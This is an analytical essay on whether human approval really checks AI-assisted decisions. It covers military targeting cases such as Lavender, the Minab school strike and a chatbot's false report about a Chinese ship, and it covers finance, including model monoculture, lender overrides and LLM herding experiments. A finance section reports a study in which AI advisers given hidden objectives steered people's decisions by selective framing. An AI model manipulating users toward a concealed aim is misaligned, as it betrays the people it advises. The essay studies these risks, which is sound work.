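Lavender is an Israeli system for identifying suspected Hamas members in Gaza. In 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that military personnel had often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's output early in the war, despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time (cited in Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). One source told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

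If that account is accurate, the people approving targets lacked both the time and the independent information to catch the system's errors. Suppose the system listed 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake. Checking that each person was male would remove any women among those 100, but it would leave every male civilian on the list.

The officers did not necessarily show automation bias. If they knew that the system was wrong 10% of the time and their superiors had decided to accept that error rate, the failure was in the policy. The reports also suggest option suppression, because reviewers apparently had few real alternatives to approving or refusing the strike.

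The Israeli military rejected the magazine's account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that its systems were tools for analysts, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, since officers under pressure may skip an examination that the rules require. The reported 20 seconds could be the entire human review or a last look after other analysts had spent hours on the file, and only the second is compatible with effective approval. A log of who examined each target, for how long and using what evidence could probably settle this, but interviews and official denials can't.

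### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

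The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official database for developing targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

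The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Minab site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven Smart System, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The site then went through further human reviews. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express summary of Bloomberg's reporting, confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout.

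The reviewers seem to have had enough authority. Military experts told Semafor, a news site, that anyone who had identified the target as a school would have got it removed from the list. But the reviewers lacked independent information, because every stage of review relied on the same old classification. Any lawyer who asks whether a naval facility is a lawful target will correctly answer yes, so adding reviewers helps only if some of them look at different evidence.

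The officials also say that some personnel at Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI. These personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

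Bad data therefore seems to be the main cause, though automation bias probably contributed. Anyone who skipped a check because Maven had raised no alarm made an error of omission, like the students who missed events that their flight aid failed to announce. The flight aid was designed to announce events, but if Palantir is right, some of Centcom's staff were relying on an alarm that Maven didn't have.

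Option suppression fits less well, because the reviewers were missing a fact. However, the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams are a source of alternatives, because they develop lower-risk ways to strike as well as checking facts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and nobody knows whether one would have revealed the school.

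*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a competing account. It cites former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, who blamed the analysts who had built the target lists over many years. In their view, AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site that planners had probably selected long before. They also thought AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or by searching the internet, where business listings mentioned the school.

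Albergotti published this in March, six months before the account from officials in the inquiry. The later account deserves more weight because those officials were directly involved, though they too were anonymous and could share only some of what they knew. The target record was out of date in both accounts, but they differ on whether Maven made people less careful. Staff had missed the change several times since 2019, presumably when they weren't working to a deadline of a few days, so the same mistake could well have happened without Maven.

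The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it here. If Centcom skipped vetting, making it mandatory might prevent a repeat, but if Centcom vetted the site and still missed the school, the procedure itself needs to be fixed.

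In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He may well be right, but that would establish only formal approval. A United Nations fact-finding mission applied a standard closer to effective approval. It concluded that the United States had failed "to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

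The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could resolve some of these questions. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the report within 30 days of completing it.

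### Changes to Maven

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven, new open sources for tracking where civilians are, and AI checks of how buildings are used. Some officials and experts it cites privately think the chance of a similar incident remains high.

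The new data may matter more than the new AI, because a program that checks only the old target record will return the same classification. Comparing that record with maps, business listings or recent images could reveal that the target is a school. The Pentagon has not published how many invalid targets the checks catch or how many valid ones they wrongly flag.

The checks could also encourage the habit that contributed to the strike. Some staff expected warnings from Maven when it apparently wasn't designed to give them, and now they have good reason to expect them. Suppose reviewers alone would find 50% of misclassified sites and the software finds 80%. Only 10% would get through if the reviewers keep working as before and their misses are unrelated to the software's, but 20% would if the reviewers stop checking and rely on the software. That is still better than the original 50%, so the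 new functions are probably worth having, but Centcom would lose a quarter of the improvement possible with both software and human review.

### The report on a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN disclosed that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The incident took place in the spring, during the war with Iran. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, relays CNN's account in detail:

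1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
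4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's mistake. They called off the boarding.

CNN's sources were anonymous. Four of them described the advanced preparations, and one gave the opinion that the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the Pacific branch didn't respond to CNN, and Centcom didn't immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

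CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unclear how officials discovered the error. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that there is no information about what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot's interpretation was wrong.

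Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion without checking it properly. But CNN's account doesn't show that the analyst had contrary evidence at hand, and it also matters how hard the conclusion was to check. The mistake would be hard to excuse if the manifest plainly listed tractor parts, but a human expert might have made it too if the manifest listed equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses.

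The term is harder to apply to the officials who prepared the boarding, because they may not have known that AI was involved. They had a report in the format they were used to trusting, so from their position the problem was bad data. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question or explain where their information came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

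The formatting step could have made this worse, because a standard report makes a chatbot's claim look like an analyst's finding. Some readers would have asked for the evidence if they had seen a chatbot transcript. If the report had said that a chatbot identified the cargo, and had shown the relevant part of the manifest beside that statement, someone might have checked the claim hours or days earlier. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules specifies how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

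Still, human review did stop this operation. Officials had just enough time, they looked beyond the report's conclusion, and someone had the authority to call off the boarding. If every boarding requires such a check, the procedure worked, although dangerously late, but the United States was lucky if officials checked only because one officer happened to have doubts.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time | Independent information | Competence | Authority to refuse | Main failure |
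|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Very short | Some, contradicting the system | Rote training | Yes | Automation bias, encouraged by procedure |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Short, during a sea fight | Correct data available | Trained, under extreme stress | Yes | Misreading correct data |
| Lavender, on *+972*'s account | Seconds | Very little | Unknown | Unclear | Cursory review, perhaps by policy |
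| Minab, 2026 | Compressed | Little or none reached reviewers | Some misunderstood Maven | Yes | Old data, probably with automation bias |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Just enough | Found by the late check | Sufficient for the late check | Yes | False AI-assisted intelligence |

None of these accounts shows whether anyone would have faced consequences for refusing, so the table omits that condition, though it may have mattered. An officer who delays part of a president's opening attack takes a visible risk, while one who approves a target after several colleagues have can share any blame with them.

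Authority was the condition least often missing, and it is the one that a rule requiring human approval most directly provides. The rule doesn't give the officer a current photograph of the building or another hour to study it.

### Speed and time for judgment

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that faster tools can make approval more effective. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how, in a perfect world, people could leave more technical detail to software and spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war.

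She also warns that human oversight of a machine can create a false sense of security and may even increase the risk of accidents. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for instance, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The comparison has limits, since engineers can test a catapult launch thousands of times against a clear standard of success. When the question is whether a building is still a naval facility, a person with a recent photograph may have information the computer lacks.

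Whether faster software gives staff more time to review each target depends on how many targets they have to consider. Suppose a targeting cell has 100 hours of staff time before an operation, and preparing a target by hand takes 50 minutes. Preparing 100 targets uses 5,000 of the 6,000 available minutes, leaving ten minutes to review each one. If software cuts preparation to one minute per target and the list stays at 100, the staff can spend 59 minutes reviewing each target. If the list grows to 1,000, they have five minutes each, half of what they had before. They have more review time per target than before only if the list stays below about 545.

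In Iran, the United States seems to have used much of the extra speed to strike more targets sooner. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower attack might have cost American lives. But these reasons for speed apply only weakly to checking fixed sites. The school had been visible in satellite images for years, so analysts could have checked it long before anyone set a date for the war.

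Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly. These are informed warnings rather than measurements, but they identify the weak point in the argument that speed frees time: commanders may demand more output instead.

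Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western forces cannot combine targeting at machine speed with their present model of human oversight. He wants them to redesign oversight, and allied governments to agree which judgments should stay human before they fully integrate AI systems. British targeting doctrine offers a starting point. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether forces should carry it out. A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or alienate a community whose help the force needs.

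This would be a good use of the time that software saves, because deciding whether to strike at all reintroduces the option of not striking. It wouldn't have been enough in Minab, where both advisers would have been judging the strike as an attack on a naval facility and might reasonably have approved it. Someone also has to confirm what the building is. A command could protect time for that by setting a minimum review time per target and limiting the number of targets accordingly.

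### How often approval works

All five cases became public because something went wrong or nearly did. An officer who removes a bad target from a list rarely makes the news. One famous exception is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. His story became famous because he was right, so it is no more representative than the five cases.

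If two military commands each struck one school by mistake, the news reports would look the same even if their reviewers had caught very different shares of the errors. One command's reviewers might have removed 50 of the 51 misclassified sites on its target list, or 98%, while the other's missed the only one on its list.

To estimate how well human approval works, researchers would need a sample of recommendations chosen without regard to outcome, including those that overseers rejected. They would also need to know which recommendations were correct, and that is as hard to establish for rejected targets as for untried plans. Armed forces could get a partial estimate by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many the reviewers find.

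Studies of whole campaigns avoid singling out individual disasters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examines early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This weakens confident claims that such tools make strikes safer. But the number of strikes, the rules for launching them and the places they hit can all change at the same time as the software, so the increase doesn't show that AI caused the harm. Casualty figures also don't show how many strikes an overseer refused.

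## Shared models and overlooked alternatives in finance

Lenders, unlike most commanders, soon learn which of their decisions worked out, so researchers can test what happens when people overrule a model. Software can remove alternatives inside one firm before a committee meets. If many firms use similar models and make the same choice, alternatives can also disappear from the whole market, a problem that a single military headquarters doesn't have.

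### Filters inside a firm

An investment idea usually has to pass several filters. An approved list names the assets that staff may buy, a risk limit caps how much the portfolio could plausibly lose, and in lending, a score threshold excludes borrowers below a set credit score. An optimiser then picks the final mix from what is left. Each filter has a sensible purpose. A committee that set the limits itself knows roughly what they rule out, but it is less likely to know which assets the optimiser gave a weight of zero.

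Suppose, using invented figures, that a pension fund analyst wants to buy insurance against a market crash. It costs 1% of the fund's value a year and pays 15% in a year with a crash. A risk model fitted to ten calm years puts the annual chance of a crash at 2%, which makes the insurance worth only 0.3% of the fund a year, so the optimiser leaves it out. If the true chance is above 6.7%, the insurance is worth more than it costs, even before counting the benefit of having cash when shares have collapsed and pensions are due. The committee won't hear about the insurance unless the analyst raises it.

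Score thresholds can also make mistaken rejections hard to detect. A lender that rejects everyone who scores below 60 never learns how many of them would have repaid, because people without loans leave no repayment record.

Firms vary in how strictly they enforce such filters. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied suppliers that sold on credit and bought credit scores from a company called Credit2B. Some of their credit staff had to follow the recommended credit line exactly, while others could depart from it slightly or with a senior manager's approval. Most firms required the credit report in the loan paperwork, so an employee who disagreed with the score had to argue against a document in the file.

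### The London Whale

A firm can also weaken a filter that gets in its way. JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss of 2012 is a well-documented case, although it predates current AI and the risk model at its centre ran partly on spreadsheets. The bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts.

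One of the main safeguards was a limit on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in every hundred. In January 2012 the office broke its limit. Later that month it adopted a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate subcommittee that investigated the affair. This put the office back within its limit, and the position kept growing.

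The bank's own inquiry found that staff had copied data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the formula gave half the intended result and made the market look less volatile than it was.

Other measures gave plenty of warning. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the actual loss, but a senior risk officer in the unit dismissed the estimate as garbage.

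Automation bias explains only part of this. The staff believed the model that allowed them to carry on and rejected the other. Someone who blindly trusted every model would have faced two incompatible numbers and might have asked why they differed. Firms that run several AI systems could repeat the mistake, because a second model offers no protection if people trust it only when its results match the first model's.

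### Ten firms and one model

JPMorgan was the only institution to make this mistake, and it survived. Shared-model risk is the risk that many institutions err together because they use the same or similar models, data or vendors.

Suppose ten firms each have a 5% chance of misjudging an asset. On average, half a firm gets it wrong, however the firms make their decisions. What changes is how the mistakes cluster:

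| How the firms decide | Chance that at least one errs | Chance that at least five err together |
|---|---|---|
| All ten independently | 40% | 6 in 100,000 |
| Three share a model, seven independently | 34% | 222 in 100,000 |
| Five share a model, five independently | 26% | 5,000 in 100,000 |
| All ten share a model | 5% | 5,000 in 100,000 |

Sharing a model makes it less likely that at least one firm errs, but raises the chance that half the market errs at once from 6 in 100,000 to 5 in 100, a nearly 800-fold increase. That risk is already at its maximum when five of the ten firms share the model, so a supervisor shouldn't take much comfort from the five that don't.

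A shared model might also be more accurate than the ones it replaces. If it errs only 2% of the time, the average number of mistakes falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the chance of a joint failure is still 2 in 100. In this example, the shared model is worse for the market if the extra damage from a joint failure exceeds about 15 times the cost of one firm's mistake. The extra damage could easily be that large if all the firms have to sell the same asset in the same week, but probably wouldn't be if each has only turned down a good customer.

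Contrary positions matter because every seller needs a buyer. If ten funds sell because they use the same model, the price has to fall until someone outside the group is willing to buy. Two funds with a different view could buy earlier. Their view might be wrong on average and still help everyone else when the common model fails.

Like military staffs, firms were never fully independent. They read the same credit ratings and often copied one another long before they had language models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) quotes earlier legal scholars who argued that methods of credit assessment had converged and failed together when economic conditions changed before the post-2008 recession. A shared vendor does not guarantee the same decisions, since two pension funds with different mandates can run the same risk software and hold quite different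 portfolios. The table's bottom row is an extreme case, and a supervisor can usefully ask how far a market has moved towards it.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. They show that it can do harm even if conditions never change and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. This harm is different from the usual worry, which is that a shared algorithm will fail for everyone when conditions change.

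In their model, two firms each want one candidate from the same pool, such as job applicants or borrowers. Each firm ranks the pool using either its own staff or an algorithm available to both. Staff at the two firms make unrelated mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

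Suppose three borrowers are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing in profit. A lender's staff rank the best borrower first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The values are invented, and the other probabilities come from the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which rankings become less likely the more pairs they put in the wrong order.) A lender's average profit then depends on what its rival does:

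| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Lender uses its own staff | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Lender uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

The lender earns more by using the algorithm, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both adopt the algorithm, and each earns $123,600 instead of the $124,100 it would have earned if both had kept their own staff.

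With the algorithm, the lender that chooses first makes about $4,300 more than before, because its ranking is better, but the lender that chooses second makes about $5,400 less. If the first lender overlooks the best borrower, a second lender that relies on its own staff has a fair chance of spotting her, while one that uses the same ranking is more likely to overlook her too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of staff accuracy, some algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on either list is worth more on average than the second choice on the same list. The other is that a firm that chooses after its rival does better when the rival used a less accurate ranking.

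The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. If the rival uses it, a firm prefers its own staff, because an independent ranking is worth more to whoever chooses second. As the algorithm improves, there comes a point where the firm would earn the same with either one against a rival that uses the algorithm. But it would earn more if both firms used staff, because its rival would be a weaker competitor. Both firms are therefore worse off using the algorithm than if neither had it. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but their combined earnings are still lower than if neither had it.

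The theorem establishes that such a loss is possible, but not that it is large. In one of the paper's examples, total profit is about 4% lower than it would have been with human evaluators, and in another, each of three firms earns roughly 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much better than the staff, total profit rises even though the firms share it. Sharing makes no difference under Plackett–Luce, another common ranking model, and with 15 candidates and a particular kind of random error, a firm can even do better by sharing its rival's ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

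In the two-firm model, welfare is the firms' combined gains, so it excludes a rejected borrower's own loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat that loss as a separate concern, because every lender may reject someone whom the shared algorithm misjudges. The model also fits loans better than shares, since only one of the two firms can take each candidate, while many funds can own the same company.

Still, this kind of loss would be hard to notice, and it can happen without anyone being biased or careless. Each lender can test the algorithm against its own staff, correctly find that the algorithm is better, and never see that the market as a whole is slightly worse off.

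### Lenders who overrule a score

A lender might gain by letting staff depart from the model if their independent judgment is valuable. Costello and colleagues tested this with 428 lenders and close to 500,000 borrowers. All the lenders received the same kind of score and recommended credit line from Credit2B, whose model used a neural network. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half also got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended line. They were told by email and in a webinar to use it if they had private information about a customer.

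The researchers couldn't see anyone move the slider, so they compared what each firm lent with what the model had recommended. The gap between the two widened by 18% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Total lending didn't change detectably, so lenders moved credit between customers. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted money from the borrowers with the highest scores to some with lower scores.

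Over the next two months, lenders with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in payment defaults. This is good evidence that the model had undervalued some customers and that staff knew which ones. The gain was detectable only among private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. A firm that wants its staff to review fewer cases could use this result to choose which ones.

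Where several lenders competed for the same borrower, discretion made payment performance worse. But sales orders also grew more for lenders with the slider, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The credit score reflected only how likely a customer was to pay on time, while a supplier also wants to sell its goods. Costello and colleagues couldn't match orders to individual borrowers, so they treat this explanation as preliminary.

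The trial lasted only two months, and trade credit differs from a mortgage or a bond purchase. The slider also combined a tool with explicit encouragement to use one's own knowledge, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Costello was on the scoring company's advisory board, which the paper discloses. The lenders in the comparison group hadn't been following the model blindly, since the average gap between the actual loan and the recommendation was already 62% across the sample.

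Later studies agree that the benefit depends on what the person knows. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the records of a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on more soft information, such as an impression of how a business is run, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *Rise of the Machines*, a set of slides on an experiment at a large car-loan company, cites research with similar findings. Human underwriters can make better use of details when a credit file contains little information, but loan officers also have incentives to manipulate figures to get applications approved.

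In another field experiment, Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The gain in accuracy matters more than more frequent overrides would have.

### Auditors who discount AI evidence

An auditor checks a company's accounts, including estimates that nobody can verify exactly, such as the value of a loan portfolio. The company's managers supply these estimates and often have reasons to prefer flattering ones. If the audit firm's software produces a lower figure, that figure is the alternative to the managers' estimate.

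Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller adjustments to the estimate than those who believed it came from a human specialist. The difference was larger when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

In this experiment, auditors gave evidence less weight because it came from an AI system, so they made smaller adjustments to the client's estimate, which they were supposed to challenge. The experiment doesn't show that larger adjustments were always right, since the value of such an asset is uncertain. A firm that reads only about automation bias might train its staff to doubt AI output, which in this situation would make them defer more to the client.

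A follow-up study by Commerford and Jenny Ulla found that how a firm describes its AI's adaptability affects how much users trust and rely on it, according to the Gies College of Business (2025), where Ulla teaches. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, describes professionals' reluctance to use algorithms as highly dependent on context, so a single rate of "algorithm aversion among auditors" would mean little.

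### Whether language models herd

Herding means setting aside one's own information to copy other people. One of the most direct experiments suggests that AI may reduce herding, although many financial supervisors fear it will increase it. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models repeat an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

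Traders take turns buying or selling an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see the earlier trades and the current price. The price starts at 50. After one purchase it rises to 70, because the purchase suggests the buyer had a good signal. If the next trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out and the asset is worth 50 to her, so she should sell. If she copied the buyer instead, she would lose 20 on average. In this version of the game, it always pays to follow one's own signal.

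Copying can be sensible in another version, where whoever sets the price thinks traders are unlikely to have any information. The price then reacts slowly, reaching only about 58 after two purchases. A trader who has received a signal knows that there is information in the market and that the earlier buyers probably had it, so even if her own signal is bad, she should value the asset at about 69 and buy.

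Across the versions, the models followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which a trader acts the same way regardless of her signal, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and around 20% of the humans'. When the models traded this way, they tended to go against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles. This is a serious argument in AI's favour because human herding is expensive, as the rush into GameStop shares in 2021 showed.

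The models weren't perfectly rational, though. They relied too heavily on their own signals even when copying others would have been better, and they still tended not to herd after the researchers told them when it was optimal. They also gave very few rational answers when a red signal meant good news and a green one meant bad news, the reverse of what people expect. The four models, from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, are now old.

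The experiment also barely addresses shared-model risk, and Hansen and Lee acknowledge that model monoculture isn't their focus. Each trader in the game has a separate signal, but ten funds that buy the same data and run it through the same model may have only one. All ten could then follow their own information and still make the same trade. If the signal is right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that all ten are wrong. These funds would look independent in a test of herding because none is copying another.

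The theoretical paper *AI Information Cascades* analyses a population in which some people share one AI signal. If that signal is less precise than people's private ones, its users become more likely to follow the crowd. Their actions then stop revealing the AI signal, so everyone else can learn less from them.

Newer simulations with groups of models are less reassuring than Hansen and Lee's. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) placed seven leading models in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding campaigns. In a bank run, each depositor may be right to withdraw if she expects the others to, and the withdrawals cause the bank to fail. Models across the group failed to coordinate under the basic rules. Changes to commitment, information or incentives helped some models much more than others, so a safeguard that works for one vendor's model may do little for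 another's. The paper concludes that nobody can judge the safety of a financial agent by testing it in isolation.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) studied models as traders in an asset market and found that their behaviour varied so much that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. An earlier experiment by Henning and colleagues, described by Hansen and Lee, found that language models tend to price assets close to their underlying value. The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that as models grow larger or more advanced, their responses to tasks about preferences become more like people's, while their responses to tasks about beliefs follow a different pattern. Results from 2024's models may therefore not carry over to current ones.

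*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the early evidence as mixed. It adds that a measure of extreme losses doesn't distinguish sensible herding from foolish herding. A fund that has good reasons to sell alongside everyone else still pushes the price down.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Models can also steer people in one direction by design. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had people make financial and emotional decisions with the help of AI advisers. Some advisers had only a hidden objective, while others also had a set of established psychological tactics for achieving it. The advisers without the tactics influenced people's decisions nearly as much as those with them.

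This suggests that a bank can't make an adviser safe simply by forbidding manipulative language. An incentive in the adviser's instructions, such as a preference for the bank's own funds, may be enough to bias its advice. Customers would have trouble detecting this bias, because an adviser can favour one fund by describing its advantages at greater length or by leaving out a cheaper one, which is plain option suppression.

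Participants were more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people may trust an algorithm too much on quantitative questions because it seems objective, and they call for more research into the cause. Human advisers on commission have long steered customers with a hidden aim, but one instruction to a shared model could influence every customer of every bank that uses it.

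Recommendations can be distorted without anyone intending it. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports an investment experiment in which cues irrelevant to the payoffs changed language models' recommendations. According to the paper, small distortions can add up when many households rely on such systems. If a phrase in the day's news makes a model more likely to recommend selling, it may influence all of that model's users on the same morning.

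### Supervisors' assessments

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, reported in November 2024 that AI could amplify market correlations, dependence on outside suppliers, cyber risk and model risk (Finadium, *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*). In October 2025, it looked more closely at financial institutions' reliance on a small number of suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB issues fourth AI report*, 2025). It also found that authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking these risks and had significant gaps in their understanding (The Star, *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up*, 2025).

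In 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) shifted its attention towards the most capable AI models. On 31 August its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 finance ministers about frontier AI together with rising leverage in financial markets and a weak economy, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports. The FSB has also finalised 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, according to its website.

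CMS's *BoE* lists four concerns that the Bank of England set out in April 2025: the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, its use in financial markets, reliance on AI service providers, and cyber threats. A committee of MPs later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed in a letter published in April 2026 and said it was running scenario analysis and simulations, including tests for herding.

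By July 2026, the Bank was more urgently concerned about other AI risks. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports that the Bank saw a significant increase in risk from cyber and operational weaknesses, because frontier models are increasingly able to exploit software flaws. The Bank also thought share valuations had become more stretched as investors put money into AI companies. A crash in those shares could hurt even funds that have never used AI to make a decision.

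In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a report by its scientific advisers on whether features of AI create or amplify systemic risk. The report called for a measured response that might include changes to the rules on banks' financial soundness (European Systemic Risk Board, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, 2025).

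Some of what these bodies describe has already happened. Firms depend on a few suppliers, models can find and exploit software flaws, and AI shares have risen steeply. Herding by AI traders is still a projection, which is why the Bank has to simulate it. The case for shared-model risk rests on theory, laboratory experiments and older failures such as the credit models of 2008. None of the studies described here traces a market loss to language models making the same mistake.

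That offers little reassurance while authorities have such large gaps in their data. A supervisor could learn more by testing different firms' models on the same hypothetical market shock and recording what each would buy or sell. If nine out of ten would sell the same bonds, the supervisor would know before a crisis that the market was short of buyers.

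## Red teams and devil's advocates

Comparing several firms' models can reveal mistakes they share. Inside one firm or headquarters, the usual safeguard is a red team, a group assigned to attack a plan, its assumptions or a system from an opposing point of view. The term covers four different activities, each of which reveals different problems.

| Activity | Example from a river crossing | What it can find | Likely gap |
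|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the model | Engineers feed the planning software forged reports and corrupted maps | Technical faults | Plans that the software cannot represent |
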